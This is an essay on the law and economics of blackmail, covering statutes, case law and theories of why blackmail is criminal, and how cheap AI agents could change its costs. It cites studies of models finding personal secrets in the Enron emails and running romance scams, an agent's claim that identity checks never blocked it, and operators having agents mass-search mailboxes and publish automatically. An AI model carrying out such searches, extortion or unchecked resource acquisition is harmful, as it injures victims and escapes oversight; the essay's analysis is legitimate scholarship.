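# AI agents and the economics of automated blackmail and extortion

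## What blackmail is, and what changes when software can do it

Blackmail is a demand for money or something else of value, backed by a threat to reveal damaging information, usually true. It is one kind of extortion, the wider class of crimes in which someone obtains something by an unlawful threat, whether of violence, data loss or exposure. It is easy to see why most extortion is a crime, because the threatened act, such as burning down a shop, is itself illegal. Blackmail is harder to explain because revealing the information is often lawful, and so is asking people for money. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have disagreed for fifty years about why combining the two should be a crime.

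Much of that disagreement depends on quantities such as the cost of finding a secret, the sum a victim will pay to keep it, and the blackmailer's chance of going to prison. AI agents change some of these considerably. An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal, which carries out many steps without a person approving each one. Arguments developed with private detectives and disloyal servants in mind may lead to different conclusions when a program does the reading and writing.

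*Blackmail*, a paper Ginsburg and Shechtman wrote in 1979 and published in 1993, illustrates the paradox of blackmail with an example. B has photographed A, a temperance advocate, drinking whiskey. B offers to sell A the negative and threatens to give the picture to the newspapers if A won't pay. Everyone agrees that B is guilty of blackmail. Yet B could have lawfully sent the picture straight to the newspapers, and A would then have had no chance to stop it. The paradox is that two acts, each lawful alone, become a crime when combined.

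Blackmail was a crime before the paradox arose. An English statute of 1601 made it a felony to pay or receive "black-mail", which then meant protection money that armed bands collected in the northern counties. Eighteenth-century statutes on threatening letters dealt with threats to kill, to burn houses and to accuse someone of an infamous crime. As Ginsburg and Shechtman point out, none of these was puzzling, because it was unlawful both to accuse someone maliciously and to keep quiet about a real felony. Parliament first made it a crime in 1827 to demand money "with menaces, and without any reasonable or probable cause". Those words were broad enough to cover threats to do something lawful, and judges had to work out which of those threats they covered.

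### How the statutes draw the line

Section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968* now defines blackmail in English law as making an "unwarranted demand with menaces", either for gain or to cause someone a loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper means of reinforcing it. The maximum sentence is fourteen years. Because menaces include threats of violence, the offence covers much of what Americans call extortion.

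B plainly fails this test, because he has no reason to think that A owes him anything. A harder case is a lender who wants his own £500 back and threatens to tell the borrower's wife about an affair. He has good grounds for the demand, but to pass the test he would also have to believe that the threat was a proper way to collect a debt. The test depends on what the person making the demand believed, so it is awkward to apply if no person decided to make it.

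In the United States, blackmail law is almost entirely a matter of statute. An influential template is section 223.4 of the Model Penal Code, a model criminal code for the states whose drafters took up the subject in the 1950s. It treats extortion as a form of theft and lists seven threats by which a person may not obtain property:

- to injure someone or commit any other crime
- to accuse anyone of a crime
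- to expose a secret that would subject a person to "hatred, contempt or ridicule", or damage their credit or business reputation
- to take or withhold official action
- to bring about a strike or boycott, if the money is not for the group that the organiser claims to represent
- to give or withhold testimony or information about someone's legal claim
- to inflict any other harm "which would not benefit the actor"

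A person who threatens to make an accusation, reveal a secret or cause official action has a defence if they honestly claimed the property as restitution for the harm in question, or as payment for property or services. Pennsylvania's *Theft by extortion* statute follows the list almost word for word.

B's photograph falls under the item on secrets. The last item is the closest the drafters came to a general principle. It covers a professor who threatens to fail a student unless the student pays (one of the drafters' own examples), because the professor gains nothing from the failing grade, but not a customer who threatens to shop elsewhere and expects to gain by doing so. The drafters worried that a ban on all threats would cover ordinary economic bargaining, but they never explained why a threat to do something lawful should be criminal. *Intentionally Harming Others Without Benefit to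 Oneself* (2023) calls the provision "enigmatic" and argues that harm that doesn't benefit the actor can still be justified, since it may benefit third parties. In this case, A's followers might well think they benefit.

Two federal offences matter as well, both in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Section 873, headed "Blackmail", covers demanding or taking money for not informing on a violation of federal law, and carries at most one year in prison. Drinking whiskey is not a federal crime, so the section would not apply to B. Section 875(d) covers communications that threaten, with intent to extort, to injure someone's property or reputation or to accuse a person of a crime, and carries at most two years. It would apply to B if he made his threat by telephone or email across a state line. A threat of kidnapping or bodily injury made with the same intent carries up to twenty years. Prosecutors have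 used 875(d) in a case quite similar to B's. Justia's *USA v. Allison Coss* records a price of $680,000 for photographs of the actor John Stamos, and the arrest of two people near the airport where they were due to collect the cash.

### Thorne's Case and hard bargaining

Punishing lawful threats is a problem because they are common in business. An employee may threaten to quit unless the pay improves, even at the worst possible moment for the employer. English judges faced this problem in three cases about the price of cars.

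The Motor Trade Association fixed the prices at which its members sold cars, which was lawful at the time. It published a "stop list" of dealers who sold at other prices, and members refused to supply anyone on it. In 1926 the official in charge of the list, Percy Denyer, wrote to a garage in Honiton offering to keep it off the list if it paid the association £250. The owner took the letter to the police, and a jury convicted Denyer. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, upheld the conviction. Denyer's counsel had argued that a man may ask for money instead of doing something he has every right to do, but Hewart thought any blackmailer could use that excuse.

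Two years later the Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in a civil suit by a firm that wanted back £100 it had paid to the same association. Lord Justice Scrutton reasoned that if you may do something, you may also threaten to do it. He imagined a landowner who is about to build a house that will spoil his neighbour's view, and who agrees not to build it in return for £1,000. Scrutton thought nobody would let the neighbour recover the money on the ground that it was obtained by a threat.

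The association then arranged a friendly lawsuit against itself to settle the matter, and *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* reached the House of Lords in 1937. Lord Atkin rejected Scrutton's rule because the ordinary blackmailer also "normally threatens to do what he has a perfect right to do". He thought the demand for money was what needed justifying. An association that genuinely enforces a trade policy may offer a fine as the alternative to the stop list, but a man whose only purpose is "putting money in his pocket" may not. Lord Wright added that the sum had to be reasonable. The association won, and Atkin thought there had been no proper case against Denyer either.

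This works well enough for easy cases, but Ginsburg and Shechtman find it circular. Atkin allows threats that serve a lawful business interest, and the dispute was over whether selling one's silence can be a lawful business interest.

American judges have since found a somewhat sharper test, under which a threat to someone's reputation is extortion unless the demand and the threat are both connected to a plausible claim of right. A club may threaten to publish a list of members who owe dues, but it may not threaten to reveal a member's sexual indiscretions, even to collect the same dues. Raggi (2023) applied this test in *United States of America v. Michael Avenatti*, upholding the conviction of a lawyer who threatened Nike with a damaging press conference unless it paid his client $1.5 million and paid him and a colleague a further $15 million to $25 million in fees. Avenatti had no claim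 of his own against Nike, though his client may have had one.

The line between hard bargaining and blackmail remains difficult to draw in commerce. In the UK Supreme Court case *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel* (2021), an airline had cut a travel agent's allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and given notice to end their contract, as it was entitled to do. Facing ruin, the agent waived its claims to unpaid commission. The judges accepted that a lawful threat can sometimes invalidate a contract, and cited the crime of blackmail as one reason. They still held the agent to its waiver, and Lord Hodge wrote that courts will rarely find that a lawful threat amounts to duress in commercial negotiation.

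### The steps of a blackmail

A blackmailer has to find a secret, judge what it is worth to the victim, make the demand, bargain, collect the money, and carry out the threat or drop it. Someone who does this by hand can manage only a few victims at a time. The evidence on how much of this work an AI agent can take over is uneven.

Of the steps in blackmail, finding secrets is the one with the most direct evidence that software can do it. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had a language model search the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from the failed energy company. Without human intervention, the model found highly sensitive personal information, including an executive's affair with another employee. They considered some of the attacks they studied still too expensive to run widely in 2025, but expected cheaper models to strengthen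 the incentive to run them.

To judge what a secret is worth, a blackmailer has to estimate the victim's willingness to pay, which is the most the victim would give to keep it hidden. A mailbox that reveals an affair may also reveal a salary, so a model that can find the affair can probably find the salary too. This is an inference, because the Enron result covers finding secrets but not pricing them.

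The nearest evidence on the conversation that follows comes from romance scams. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested AI agents as romance scammers in a synthetic online environment. The most advanced models' safety features held up, and very small models were not capable enough. Mid-sized open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's supervision because their parameters are public, could do the work at less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. The result doesn't carry over directly to blackmail, which relies on fear rather than affection. But both crimes involve a long personal exchange that ends in a payment, and keeping up that exchange used to take hours of a person's time.

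To send messages and receive money, an agent needs an email account and somewhere for the money to go. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduced a message whose sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent with a rented server, a mail server it had set up itself and a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75. According to the message, identity checks had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours". Nobody has verified this, and the agent's task was to earn a few dollars honestly, so the message is only weak evidence that an agent could set up what it needs for blackmail.

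Carrying out the threat is easy for any program that can send email. Deciding whether to do so is harder. As Ginsburg and Shechtman observe, the blackmailer gains nothing from the victim by publishing the photograph. Publication can't be undone, and it leaves the blackmailer with no silence to sell. Apart from spite, the only reason to publish is to convince future victims that the blackmailer follows through. A victim who understands this may doubt that refusing will lead to publication, and without that belief the threat isn't credible.

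### When an attempt pays

A simple condition ties these steps together. An attempt at blackmail pays if

q × P > c + s

Here q is the chance of finding a secret that the victim will pay to hide, and P is the average payment from victims who pay. The cost of search and negotiation is c. The expected punishment, s, is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity in money terms. Both c and s are averages over every attempt, including the many that turn up nothing.

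Suppose, for illustration, that q is 2% and P is $500, so that an attempt brings in $10 on average. If the search costs $200, nobody who is after money will bother, even where the police never catch anyone. Fifty searches would cost $10,000 and produce, on average, one payment of $500. To break even, the blackmailer would need victims who pay $10,000 each, or targets chosen so well that two in five have something to hide and will pay. This suggests why blackmail by hand should tend to target the rich, as in the Stamos case, or rely on secrets that someone came across without searching.

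Now suppose the search costs $1. Fifty attempts then cost $50 and still bring in $500, so an attempt is worth making unless the expected punishment, s, exceeds $9. Even $9 can be hard to reach, because s is small whenever capture is unlikely. If an offender would pay $90,000 to avoid the sentence, a one in 10,000 chance of receiving it comes to $9. The old search cost was enough to protect people of modest means with hardly any deterrence from the law. When a search costs $1, they are protected only if the law deters offenders or something else raises c or lowers q or P.

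The condition shows when blackmail is profitable, but not why it should be a crime. Yerokhin (2019) reviews the economic literature in *Blackmail*, an encyclopedia entry, and finds no universally agreed rationale for criminalizing it. The proposed rationales fall into four groups. Ginsburg and Shechtman are among those who object that blackmail is wasteful, because people spend resources uncovering secrets only to conceal them again. William Landes and Richard Posner started a second group in 1975 by treating blackmail as private law enforcement, in which the blackmailer collects a kind of fine, and asking whether such fines would deter too much or too little. Writers in a third group argue that the blackmailer is selling something that belongs to people outside the bargain, such as the spouse or the voters who would have wanted to know the secret. Those in the fourth argue that blackmail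 wrongs the victim, whom the blackmailer coerces or exploits even when the secret is true.

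## The view that blackmail wastes resources

Economists who object to blackmail as waste start their analysis before the blackmailer has learned the secret. In Ginsburg and Shechtman's main example, B works out that $200 of research will uncover something that A would pay $300 to hide. If blackmail is legal, B does the research, makes the threat and comes out $100 ahead, while A is $300 poorer. The hush money passes from A to B, so it cancels out when everyone's gains and losses are added up. The $200 is a net loss because it paid for work that could have produced something, but instead left the secret as hidden as before.

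This gives Ginsburg and Shechtman an answer to the paradox. Few people will spend $200 to learn a stranger's secret if they can only tell it to someone. They may well spend it if they can sell their silence, so the law leaves them free to talk and forbids the sale. McAdams (1996), in *Group Norms, Gossip, and Blackmail*, notes that in blackmail, as in theft, the offender's net gain is smaller than the victim's loss, because the offender had to spend something to bring about the transfer.

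### The newspaper and the fence

Suppose a newspaper would pay B $200 for the story. B spends $180 on research and then decides that publishing would be wrong. Ginsburg and Shechtman would let him ask A for up to $200, which is what he gives up by not selling to the paper. With that limit, he would have done the same research whether or not A could pay him to keep quiet. If he could ask for $300, he would also take on investigations costing $250, which no newspaper would fund.

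Existing law is less favorable to B. The Model Penal Code's item on secrets applies whatever price B demands, and it's hard to picture a court working out what a tabloid would have paid for a photograph of a temperance advocate with a glass of whiskey.

The same reasoning applies to threats that don't involve secrets, and Ginsburg and Shechtman use the example of a fence. B wants to build one for privacy, but it would block A's view of a mountain. The heights here are only illustrative. Each extra foot gives B less additional privacy than the last, and above six feet he gains none. A loses more of the view as the fence gets higher, and at ten feet the mountain is completely hidden. At four feet, another inch would harm A exactly as much as it would benefit B, so four feet is the best height for the two of them together.

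If A doesn't pay him, B will build a six-foot fence. A can pay him to stop at four feet, and both will be better off, because the last two feet hurt A more than they help B. This is ordinary bargaining, and B would gladly build the six-foot fence if A refused to pay. Now suppose that B threatens to build to ten feet. He doesn't want a ten-foot fence and would lose money building one. The neighbours will probably still settle on four feet, but B will get a bigger payment for the same fence.

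The bigger payment is only a transfer, but the threat wastes resources in other ways. The two sides start further apart and have more to haggle over. A neighbour who cares little for mountains and would have accepted a six-foot fence now has to negotiate to avoid a ten-foot one. B may even put up the top four feet and take them down again to prove he means it. A lawmaker can't know that four feet is the best height for these neighbours, but a court can tell the two threats apart by asking whether B would gain anything from a taller fence.

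From this they derive a general rule. The law should punish threats to do something unlawful. It should also punish threats to do something lawful if carrying them out would use up resources and give the threatener nothing except the satisfaction of spite or a reputation for following through. It should allow threats to do something lawful if carrying them out would bring the threatener a material benefit.

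The rule comes close to the Model Penal Code's last item, on harm that "would not benefit the actor". It would also cover a rich man who threatens to enter a trade unless the firms already in it pay him to stay out, if he has never shown any interest in the trade and would lose money by entering. Its result is stranger when a bookmaker threatens to reveal a gambler's debts to the gambler's pious parents. Ginsburg and Shechtman would treat this as bargaining if the bookmaker reasonably expects the parents to pay, and as blackmail if he doesn't.

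Economists don't usually judge what people enjoy, and Ginsburg and Shechtman concede that economic theory gives no reason to disregard spite. They leave it out on practical grounds, because courts can't read B's mind and a man who really wanted a spite fence would normally build it.

### Bargaining and precautions

Ronald Coase reached a similar conclusion by thinking about the deal itself. The Coase theorem, which grew out of his 1960 paper, holds that if bargaining cost nothing, people would trade a right until whoever valued it most held it, no matter who held it first. Extortion seemed to be a problem for the theorem, because someone might threaten to open a polluting factory just to collect a payment for not opening it. Medema (2014), in *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’*, finds that the conclusions economists reached about this problem in the 1960s and 1970s depended on the assumptions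 in their models.

Coase discussed blackmail in a 1987 lecture, published the following year. Bargaining takes money and effort in practice, and he thought it undesirable to spend them on deals that produce nothing. It would be better, he said, if nobody collected the blackmailer's information and "the resources were used to produce something of value". *Truth and consequences* (Gordon 1993) contrasts blackmail with an ordinary bargain, which moves something to a person who values it more. Blackmail doesn't do this, because the blackmailer never wanted to publish and the secret stays where it would have been if the blackmail had never happened. George Daly and Fred Giertz had concluded in 1975 that extortion therefore makes society poorer whenever bargaining uses any resources.

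In *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, Shavell (1993) argues that without a ban on blackmail, people would fear having to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing behavior secret. They would take "excessive precautions" against workmen and anyone else who might happen to see them, or give up some innocent activities altogether. People could suffer these losses even if no blackmailer ever contacted them.

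### When a search costs $2

AI agents can reduce what the blackmailer spends on searching and bargaining. Suppose the research in Ginsburg and Shechtman's example costs $2 instead of $200. (This and the other calculations with $2 searches are illustrations.) The waste falls by 99%, and $298 of the $300 becomes pure transfer, which is neither good nor bad under the theory, even though A is as badly off as before.

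On this view, a single act of blackmail is less objectionable the fewer resources it uses. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that waste explains why blackmail is a crime. *Blackmail and "Economic" Analysis* (Block and McGee, 1998) quotes the legal scholar Sidney DeLong, who thought everyone knew that blackmail laws "are meant to do more than prevent waste". DeLong pointed out that even Coase called blackmail "moral murder" while analyzing bargaining costs.

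The objection regains some strength if cheaper searches lead to more attempts. At $2 each, 100,000 searches use as many resources as 1,000 searches at $200, so a hundredfold rise in attempts cancels the whole saving, and a larger rise wastes more than before. A rise that large is quite possible, because most people aren't worth searching at $200.

In a hypothetical city of a million people, a thousand are rich. Searching a rich person for secrets brings in $250 on average. Searching anyone else brings in $6 on average, because there is a 2% chance of finding a secret that its owner will pay $300 to hide. This example ignores punishment and the cost of haggling. If a search costs $200, blackmailers search only the rich and spend $200,000. If it costs $2, they search everyone and spend $2 million. The waste per dollar of hush money falls from 80 cents to 32 cents, but the total waste is ten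 times as large.

The waste could easily be larger. A search that costs $2 and brings in $6 is profitable, so it attracts competitors. If victims pay only the first blackmailer to reach them, and three blackmailers search the same mailbox, each has a one in three chance of the $6 and just breaks even. With free entry, rivals keep joining until they break even, at which point their combined spending equals everything the victims pay. Ginsburg and Shechtman make a more limited version of this point when they warn that prices above the newspaper's would draw new resources into prying.

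Free entry requires that rivals can get the same secrets. A blackmailer with the only copy of a stolen mailbox can keep the profit. But that profit makes stealing mailboxes worthwhile, so blackmailers may compete to steal them instead.

Potential victims can spend money too. An ordinary resident who expects to lose $6 would pay $5 for protection that works. If all one million residents buy it, the searches stop and nobody pays hush money, but the residents have spent $5 million on protection. They also lose whatever they stop doing or writing down out of fear, and that loss is harder to measure in dollars.

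| Situation in the imaginary city | Blackmailers' spending | Spending on protection | Total spending | Hush money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search costs $200 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| A search costs $2, no rivals | $2 million | $0 | $2 million | $6.2 million |
| A search costs $2, free entry | $6.2 million | $0 | $6.2 million | $6.2 million |
| Everyone buys protection | $0 | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |

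### Secrets found by accident

James Lindgren, the law professor who gave the paradox its name, objected in 1984 that the waste theory covers only blackmailers who searched for damaging information. If B just happened to have a camera with him when A ordered the whiskey, he spent nothing on research, but the law still treats him as a blackmailer.

Coase answered that the blackmail itself would still use up resources. Lindgren replied that every other bargain does too, and that people strike one only when each side expects to gain more than it uses up in haggling. The disagreement depends on what B would do if he couldn't sell his silence. If he would keep quiet, A is paying for something he would have got for free, and Gordon is right that any resources spent on bargaining are then wasted. But Lindgren thinks B might well talk, because people enjoy gossip, and in that case A gets something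 for the money. Lindgren likewise replies to Shavell that people who worry about gossip will take precautions even where blackmail is illegal.

Ginsburg and Shechtman replied in a postscript that however B came by the photograph, he would take the trouble to publish it only to make his next threat believable. In their view, even if he got it by accident, he is in the business of blackmail once he asks for money. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, later showed that a threat can't extract money if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off and he has no way to commit to it. This supports Ginsburg and Shechtman's argument when the blackmailer would find publication a chore, but not when he would enjoy it, as Lindgren's gossip would.

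James Boyle, another legal scholar, described a man who will gossip about a secret unless he is paid to keep quiet. A ban on blackmail leads him to tell the secret, because the victim can no longer pay him not to. Boyle suggested that the economic case for a ban might therefore depend on how much blackmail is accidental and how much is deliberate. Ginsburg and Shechtman replied that even the accidental blackmailer learns that secrets are profitable and may go looking for more.

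McAdams reviewed the exchange in 1996, thought that nobody had adequately answered Lindgren, and proposed his own answer. A ban on blackmail leads to too much gossip, and legal blackmail would lead to too much secrecy. He argues that social norms against gossip do more to correct the first problem than norms in favour of disclosure would do to correct the second.

As searches get cheaper, deliberate blackmail becomes more like Lindgren's case in one respect, because the blackmailer spends little to learn the secret. But his argument about gossip doesn't apply. An operator, meaning whoever starts an AI agent and gives it its goal, might have the agent search a million mailboxes for secrets to sell. The operator doesn't know the people in them and has no mutual friends to gossip with. Without the prospect of hush money, the operator wouldn't have ordered the search, and nearly all of those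 secrets would have stayed hidden. Mass searching also strengthens the case for a ban by Boyle's measure, because it adds a great deal of deliberate blackmail and hardly any of the accidental kind.

### Plenty of waste is legal

Block and McGee, libertarians who would legalise blackmail, question why the law should care about waste. They point out that people exercise to lose weight and then regain it by eating, and that a farmer may leave land idle because he likes looking at it. If using up resources without producing anything is a crime, they argue, every bankrupt belongs in prison. One might object that the bankrupt, unlike the blackmailer, at least hoped to produce something. Block and McGee don't think that hope matters, since an heir with no head for business will predictably squander a fortune, and nobody proposes to jail him for trying.

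The heir isn't a very good comparison, because the fortune he squanders is his own. A blackmailer recovers the cost of the search from a victim who would have been better off if the search had never happened. This also undermines Block and McGee's claim that a legal blackmail market would attract the right amount of investment. In most trades, revenue is a rough guide to how much customers want the product, but a blackmailer's revenue measures what the victim will pay to be rid of a problem the blackmailer created, so it doesn't show whether the search was worth doing.

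Their objection to what Ginsburg and Shechtman count as a benefit is stronger. If value is whatever people want, it's hard to see why the privacy a fence provides should count and spite shouldn't. The difficulty of reading B's mind is a practical reason a court might ignore spite, but it doesn't show that spite is worth nothing.

Block and McGee also use the accidental cases to argue for legalisation. They say that finding out whether a blackmailer did any research is expensive, so a lawmaker who wants to avoid waste should save the money and legalise all blackmail. The same difficulty could equally justify banning all of it. McAdams considers that defence of the ban and finds it unsatisfying, partly because contract law already seems to distinguish between information that people paid to find and information that they came across by chance.

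The broader challenge does expose a gap in the argument. Waste alone can't justify prison, because it would also justify imprisoning the heir. The argument must add that the blackmailer forces the cost on someone who never wanted the service, and then much of the case for punishment seems to rest on the wrong done to the victim.

### What the theory predicts

Whatever its merits as a justification, the waste theory predicts that the harm from blackmail follows the total that both sides spend on searching, bargaining and protecting themselves. This total doesn't depend on how many secrets are exposed or how much hush money is paid. In the imaginary city, the residents who buy protection never pay a blackmailer, yet the waste is 25 times what it was when a search cost $200.

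Agents could also reduce the waste. Suppose they cut the cost of each attempt to a hundredth, and blackmailers respond by making ten times as many attempts, with the same rate of success. Blackmailers' total spending falls by nine-tenths. Under the theory, this is an improvement as long as potential victims don't spend more on protection, even though ten times as many people are now paying blackmailers.

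## Blackmail as private law enforcement: the case for it and against it

People who expect to pay hush money have a reason to stop doing whatever they need to hide, and sometimes society is better off if they stop. The waste theory omits this effect, treating hush money as a transfer that changes nothing else. An embezzler who pays a blackmailer is paying something like a fine. Writers on both sides accept this, but they disagree about whether private fines would fall on the right people and be roughly the right size.

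### Hanson's case for paid gossip

The economist Robin Hanson thinks every known argument for banning blackmail fails if the ban is judged by its consequences. In *Checkmate On Blackmail*, he describes blackmail as a threat to gossip about someone unless they do what you want. Gossip is legal, and it already rewards people for learning embarrassing things about those around them. Fear of it makes people conform and wary of letting others get close. Hanson expects that allowing hush money would strengthen these effects only a little for most people. Anyone who tolerates gossip but bans blackmail must therefore believe that gossip does more good than harm now, but wouldn't if its effects were slightly stronger.

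*Blackmail Enforces Law* applies the idea to crime. Someone who finds evidence of an associate's crime could charge nearly as much for silence as the criminal would pay to avoid the sentence. Suppose a criminal would pay $50,000 to avoid a sentence and has a 5% chance of receiving it, so the expected punishment is $2,500. If blackmail were legal, and associates caught 40% of such criminals and charged them $40,000 each, the expected punishment from blackmail alone would be $16,000. Hanson also expects blackmailers to investigate more cheaply than the police do.

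Hanson concedes two drawbacks. People would confide less in anyone who could blackmail them, and he suggests that the law could forbid blackmail within certain relationships, much as courts excuse spouses and clergy from testifying. Some people would also befriend likely criminals to blackmail them later. He guesses that cheaper enforcement would outweigh these drawbacks.

Other supporters extend the argument to conduct that is wrong but legal. An article in Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, describes an imaginary company called The Truth Hurts. Women could take the company their stories about a famous comedian's sexual behaviour once he started earning a lot of money. The prospect of having to pay such a company would discourage conduct that the police can't act against.

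Hanson suspects that most people object to the blackmailer's motives rather than to the effects of blackmail. Respondents to his Twitter polls opposed blackmail in general by 3 to 1, but favoured using someone's secret to make them keep yours by 12 to 1. He argues that the harm should depend mainly on the secret, whatever the blackmailer asks for in return. In *Charity Blackmail*, he proposes testing whether greed is the problem by asking if people would let blackmailers operate legally when they give the money to charity. He doubts many people would support that.

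Polls of one economist's followers are weak evidence about the public. What the blackmailer asks for also matters in practice, because money gives people a reason to search a million strangers' mailboxes, while nobody would do that to get their own secret kept.

### Who may make the first offer

If A, the temperance advocate, hears about the photograph and offers B money to keep it private, B can usually accept legally, but if B proposes the same deal, he commits blackmail. In almost every other trade, it doesn't matter who proposes the deal. Sidney DeLong named this difference the second paradox of blackmail in 1993, and Hanson finds it the hardest part of the law to justify.

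The exemption may not cover hush money over a federal crime, because under section 873 the person who takes it may be guilty even if the criminal suggested the payment. The second paradox is therefore weaker for secrets about crime, where Hanson's argument about law enforcement is strongest.

The rule also removes the incentive to search for strangers' secrets. A can make the first offer only if he knows that B has something to sell. He may well know this if B is a former lover or a reporter who calls for comment, but he won't if B is an operator in another country who has had an AI agent read A's mail. If operators can't make the first approach, they can't collect from people who have never heard of them. A law against paying hush money at all would remove the asymmetry, but it would also stop A from buying off someone who was about to talk.

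### The libertarian argument from rights

Libertarians who follow the economist Murray Rothbard defend blackmail on principle rather than by its consequences. Rothbard held that people who may tell a secret may also sell a promise not to tell it. Block and Anderson (2000), in *Blackmail, Extortion, and Exchange*, define blackmail as trading silence for money, whoever proposes the trade, and would legalise all such trades.

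Block and Anderson contrast the blackmailer with a robber who says "your money or your life". The robber's victim already owns both and has to give up one, while the blackmailer's victim owns the money but has no right to the blackmailer's silence. They compare the deal to buying a newspaper for fifty cents, where the buyer can't expect to keep the coins and get the paper as well.

Dominiak and Wysocki (2025), in *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail*, reject this defence on libertarian grounds. Two lawful acts can easily add up to a crime, though Block thinks they can't. It is legal to be drunk and legal to be in charge of a car, but not to do both at once. In Rothbard's own theory, a man may lie about what is in a package and he may sell the package, but if he lies in order to sell it, he commits fraud. Dominiak and Wysocki argue that a blackmailer who doesn't intend to publish also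 commits fraud, because he gets money by lying about his plans.

Dominiak and Wysocki admit that their fraud argument covers only bluffers. Oddly, this means a blackmailer who really would ruin his victim is not guilty of fraud. A referee also pointed out that a bluffer could avoid guilt by forming the intention to publish. Dominiak and Wysocki reply that it is hard to intend something you have no reason to do, which is plausible for a person. But if an operator sets up an agent to publish automatically whenever a victim refuses, the threat is not a bluff, so a libertarian who wants to ban automated blackmail will need a reason other than fraud.

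### How cheap detection leads to overenforcement

If consequences matter, the question is how much punishment private enforcers would impose. Landes and Posner modeled this in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974), a working paper published as an article the next year. They were responding to Gary Becker and George Stigler, who had proposed letting private firms catch offenders and keep the fines. Landes and Posner saw blackmail as an existing example of private enforcement.

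People who consider breaking a rule weigh what they would gain against the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In the simplest version, deterrence is efficient when

f × p = h

where f is the fine, p is the probability of detection and h is the harm that the offence does to others. The numbers that follow are an illustration. If an offence does $100 of harm and the authorities catch 10% of offenders, the fine should be $1,000, because 10% of $1,000 is $100.

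The authorities could instead catch every offender and fine each one $100. But catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so catching a few offenders and fining them heavily is cheaper. In Landes and Posner's full model, the government sets the fine at the most that offenders can pay and saves money by catching fewer of them.

A private firm that keeps the $1,000 fine will spend up to $1,000 to catch someone who did $100 of harm. Other firms will join in until the average cost of catching an offender equals the fine. If the legislature raises the fine, the government can search less, but private firms will search more. Landes and Posner write that a high fine "communicates the wrong signal" to anyone who gets to keep it. They conclude that private firms would catch more offenders than is efficient, which they call overenforcement.

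Cheaper detection makes this worse. In the model, a procedural change that makes convictions cheaper raises the share of offenders caught. Suppose that AI agents raise the detection rate from 10% to 80% and the fine stays at $1,000. The expected penalty for an offence that does $100 of harm then rises from $100 to $800. Someone who would gain $300 from the offence will not commit it, even though the gain exceeds the harm by $200 in economists' accounting.

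A public authority could cut the fine to $125, which would bring the expected penalty back to $100. A blackmailer has no reason to make a similar cut, because the most a victim will pay depends on how much exposure would hurt the victim, not on how much harm the victim did.

Landes and Posner also consider a blackmailer who settles for less than the legal penalty, which leaves the criminal with a lighter punishment than the legislature intended. Either way, blackmail interferes with the government's control over the level of punishment. Where the government leaves enforcement to the injured person, the law allows something very similar to blackmail. A wronged spouse may collect evidence of adultery and threaten to use it in the divorce, but a stranger with the same evidence may not.

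A firm with a monopoly on enforcement would search less than competing firms, because it would take into account that catching more offenders leaves fewer to catch later. Competing firms ignore this, as fishers do on a shared lake. If cheap AI agents let many people become blackmailers, the model predicts more overenforcement than one large blackmailer would produce.

The model compares private enforcement with an ideal government, and Landes and Posner acknowledge that they haven't shown that real governments do better. Block and Anderson go further and argue that a private enforcer's ability to profit from searching more is good evidence that the extra search is efficient. But in the example, a firm that spends $900 to collect $1,000 makes a profit whether it prevents $100 of harm or none.

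### Lowering the penalties

Hanson says in *Blackmail Enforces Law* that if blackmail makes punishment more likely, the government can avoid overenforcement by reducing public penalties and enforcement.

Hanson's remedy might do quite well when the offender fears only the fine, as with a tax cheat who has no reputation to lose. If the government cuts the fine to $125, nobody will pay a blackmailer more than $125 to avoid it, so the legislature limits what blackmailers can charge by setting the fine.

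Cutting the official fine doesn't work when the victim fears someone other than the government. A legislature doesn't control whether a spouse will leave, or how a congregation will react when it learns that its temperance advocate drinks whiskey. If the conduct is legal, the official fine is already zero and can't be cut. Landes and Posner argue that when society decides not to regulate something, it also decides that catching people at it isn't worth the money, and blackmailers would spend that money anyway.

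Posner (1993) applied the argument to seven kinds of blackmail in *Blackmail, Privacy, and Freedom of Contract*. An ex-convict has already served the legal sentence, so hush money adds a second punishment. A person who negligently injures someone owes damages, and a blackmailer who collects first leaves less money for the injured person. Block and Anderson object that a restaurant also leaves less money for the injured person when it sells the wrongdoer a meal.

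Posner's clearest example is a married man who has told a friend that he is gay. If the friend demands money, the threat can't deter the man from being gay, since he has no choice about it. It can only make his life more expensive and lead him to spend more on hiding. In the formula, h is zero, so any positive penalty is too high. Block and Anderson reply that the ban makes blackmailers worse off to make gay people better off, and ask why gay people deserve this favor more than blackmailers do. This doesn't answer Posner's point about efficiency, which was that the threat produces only losses.

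### Laws that nobody wants fully enforced

Landes and Posner also argue that enforcers who work for profit would punish harmless conduct. Legislatures can't describe exactly the conduct they want to stop, so they write rules that forbid too much and rely on officials to ignore the harmless cases. Police overlook minor traffic offences, and building inspectors let some violations pass. A private enforcer would pursue any of these violations if doing so were profitable.

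Tight budgets have a similar effect. The US tax agency had repeatedly told Congress that extra spending on enforcement would bring in far more than it cost, and each time Congress had refused to fund it. Landes and Posner thought these refusals made sense as a way to prevent overenforcement, as did the rule limiting informers' rewards to 10% of the extra tax they brought in.

A commenter on Hanson's post made the same point more bluntly, claiming to need only an hour or two in your home or business to find an "impressive list" of violations worth reporting. An AI agent with access to a firm's files could search them for violations of thousands of pages of rules without tiring. Most of what it found would probably be the kind of violation that inspectors let pass.

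The legal scholar Donald Dripps turned the concern about control into a political theory, in which blackmail is wrong because it usurps the state's monopoly on law enforcement. *A Political Theory of Blackmail* (2009), a reply to Dripps, objects that his theory covers too many cases, too few, or both. For instance, it is hard to see what monopoly B usurps by blackmailing A when A has wronged only his own followers.

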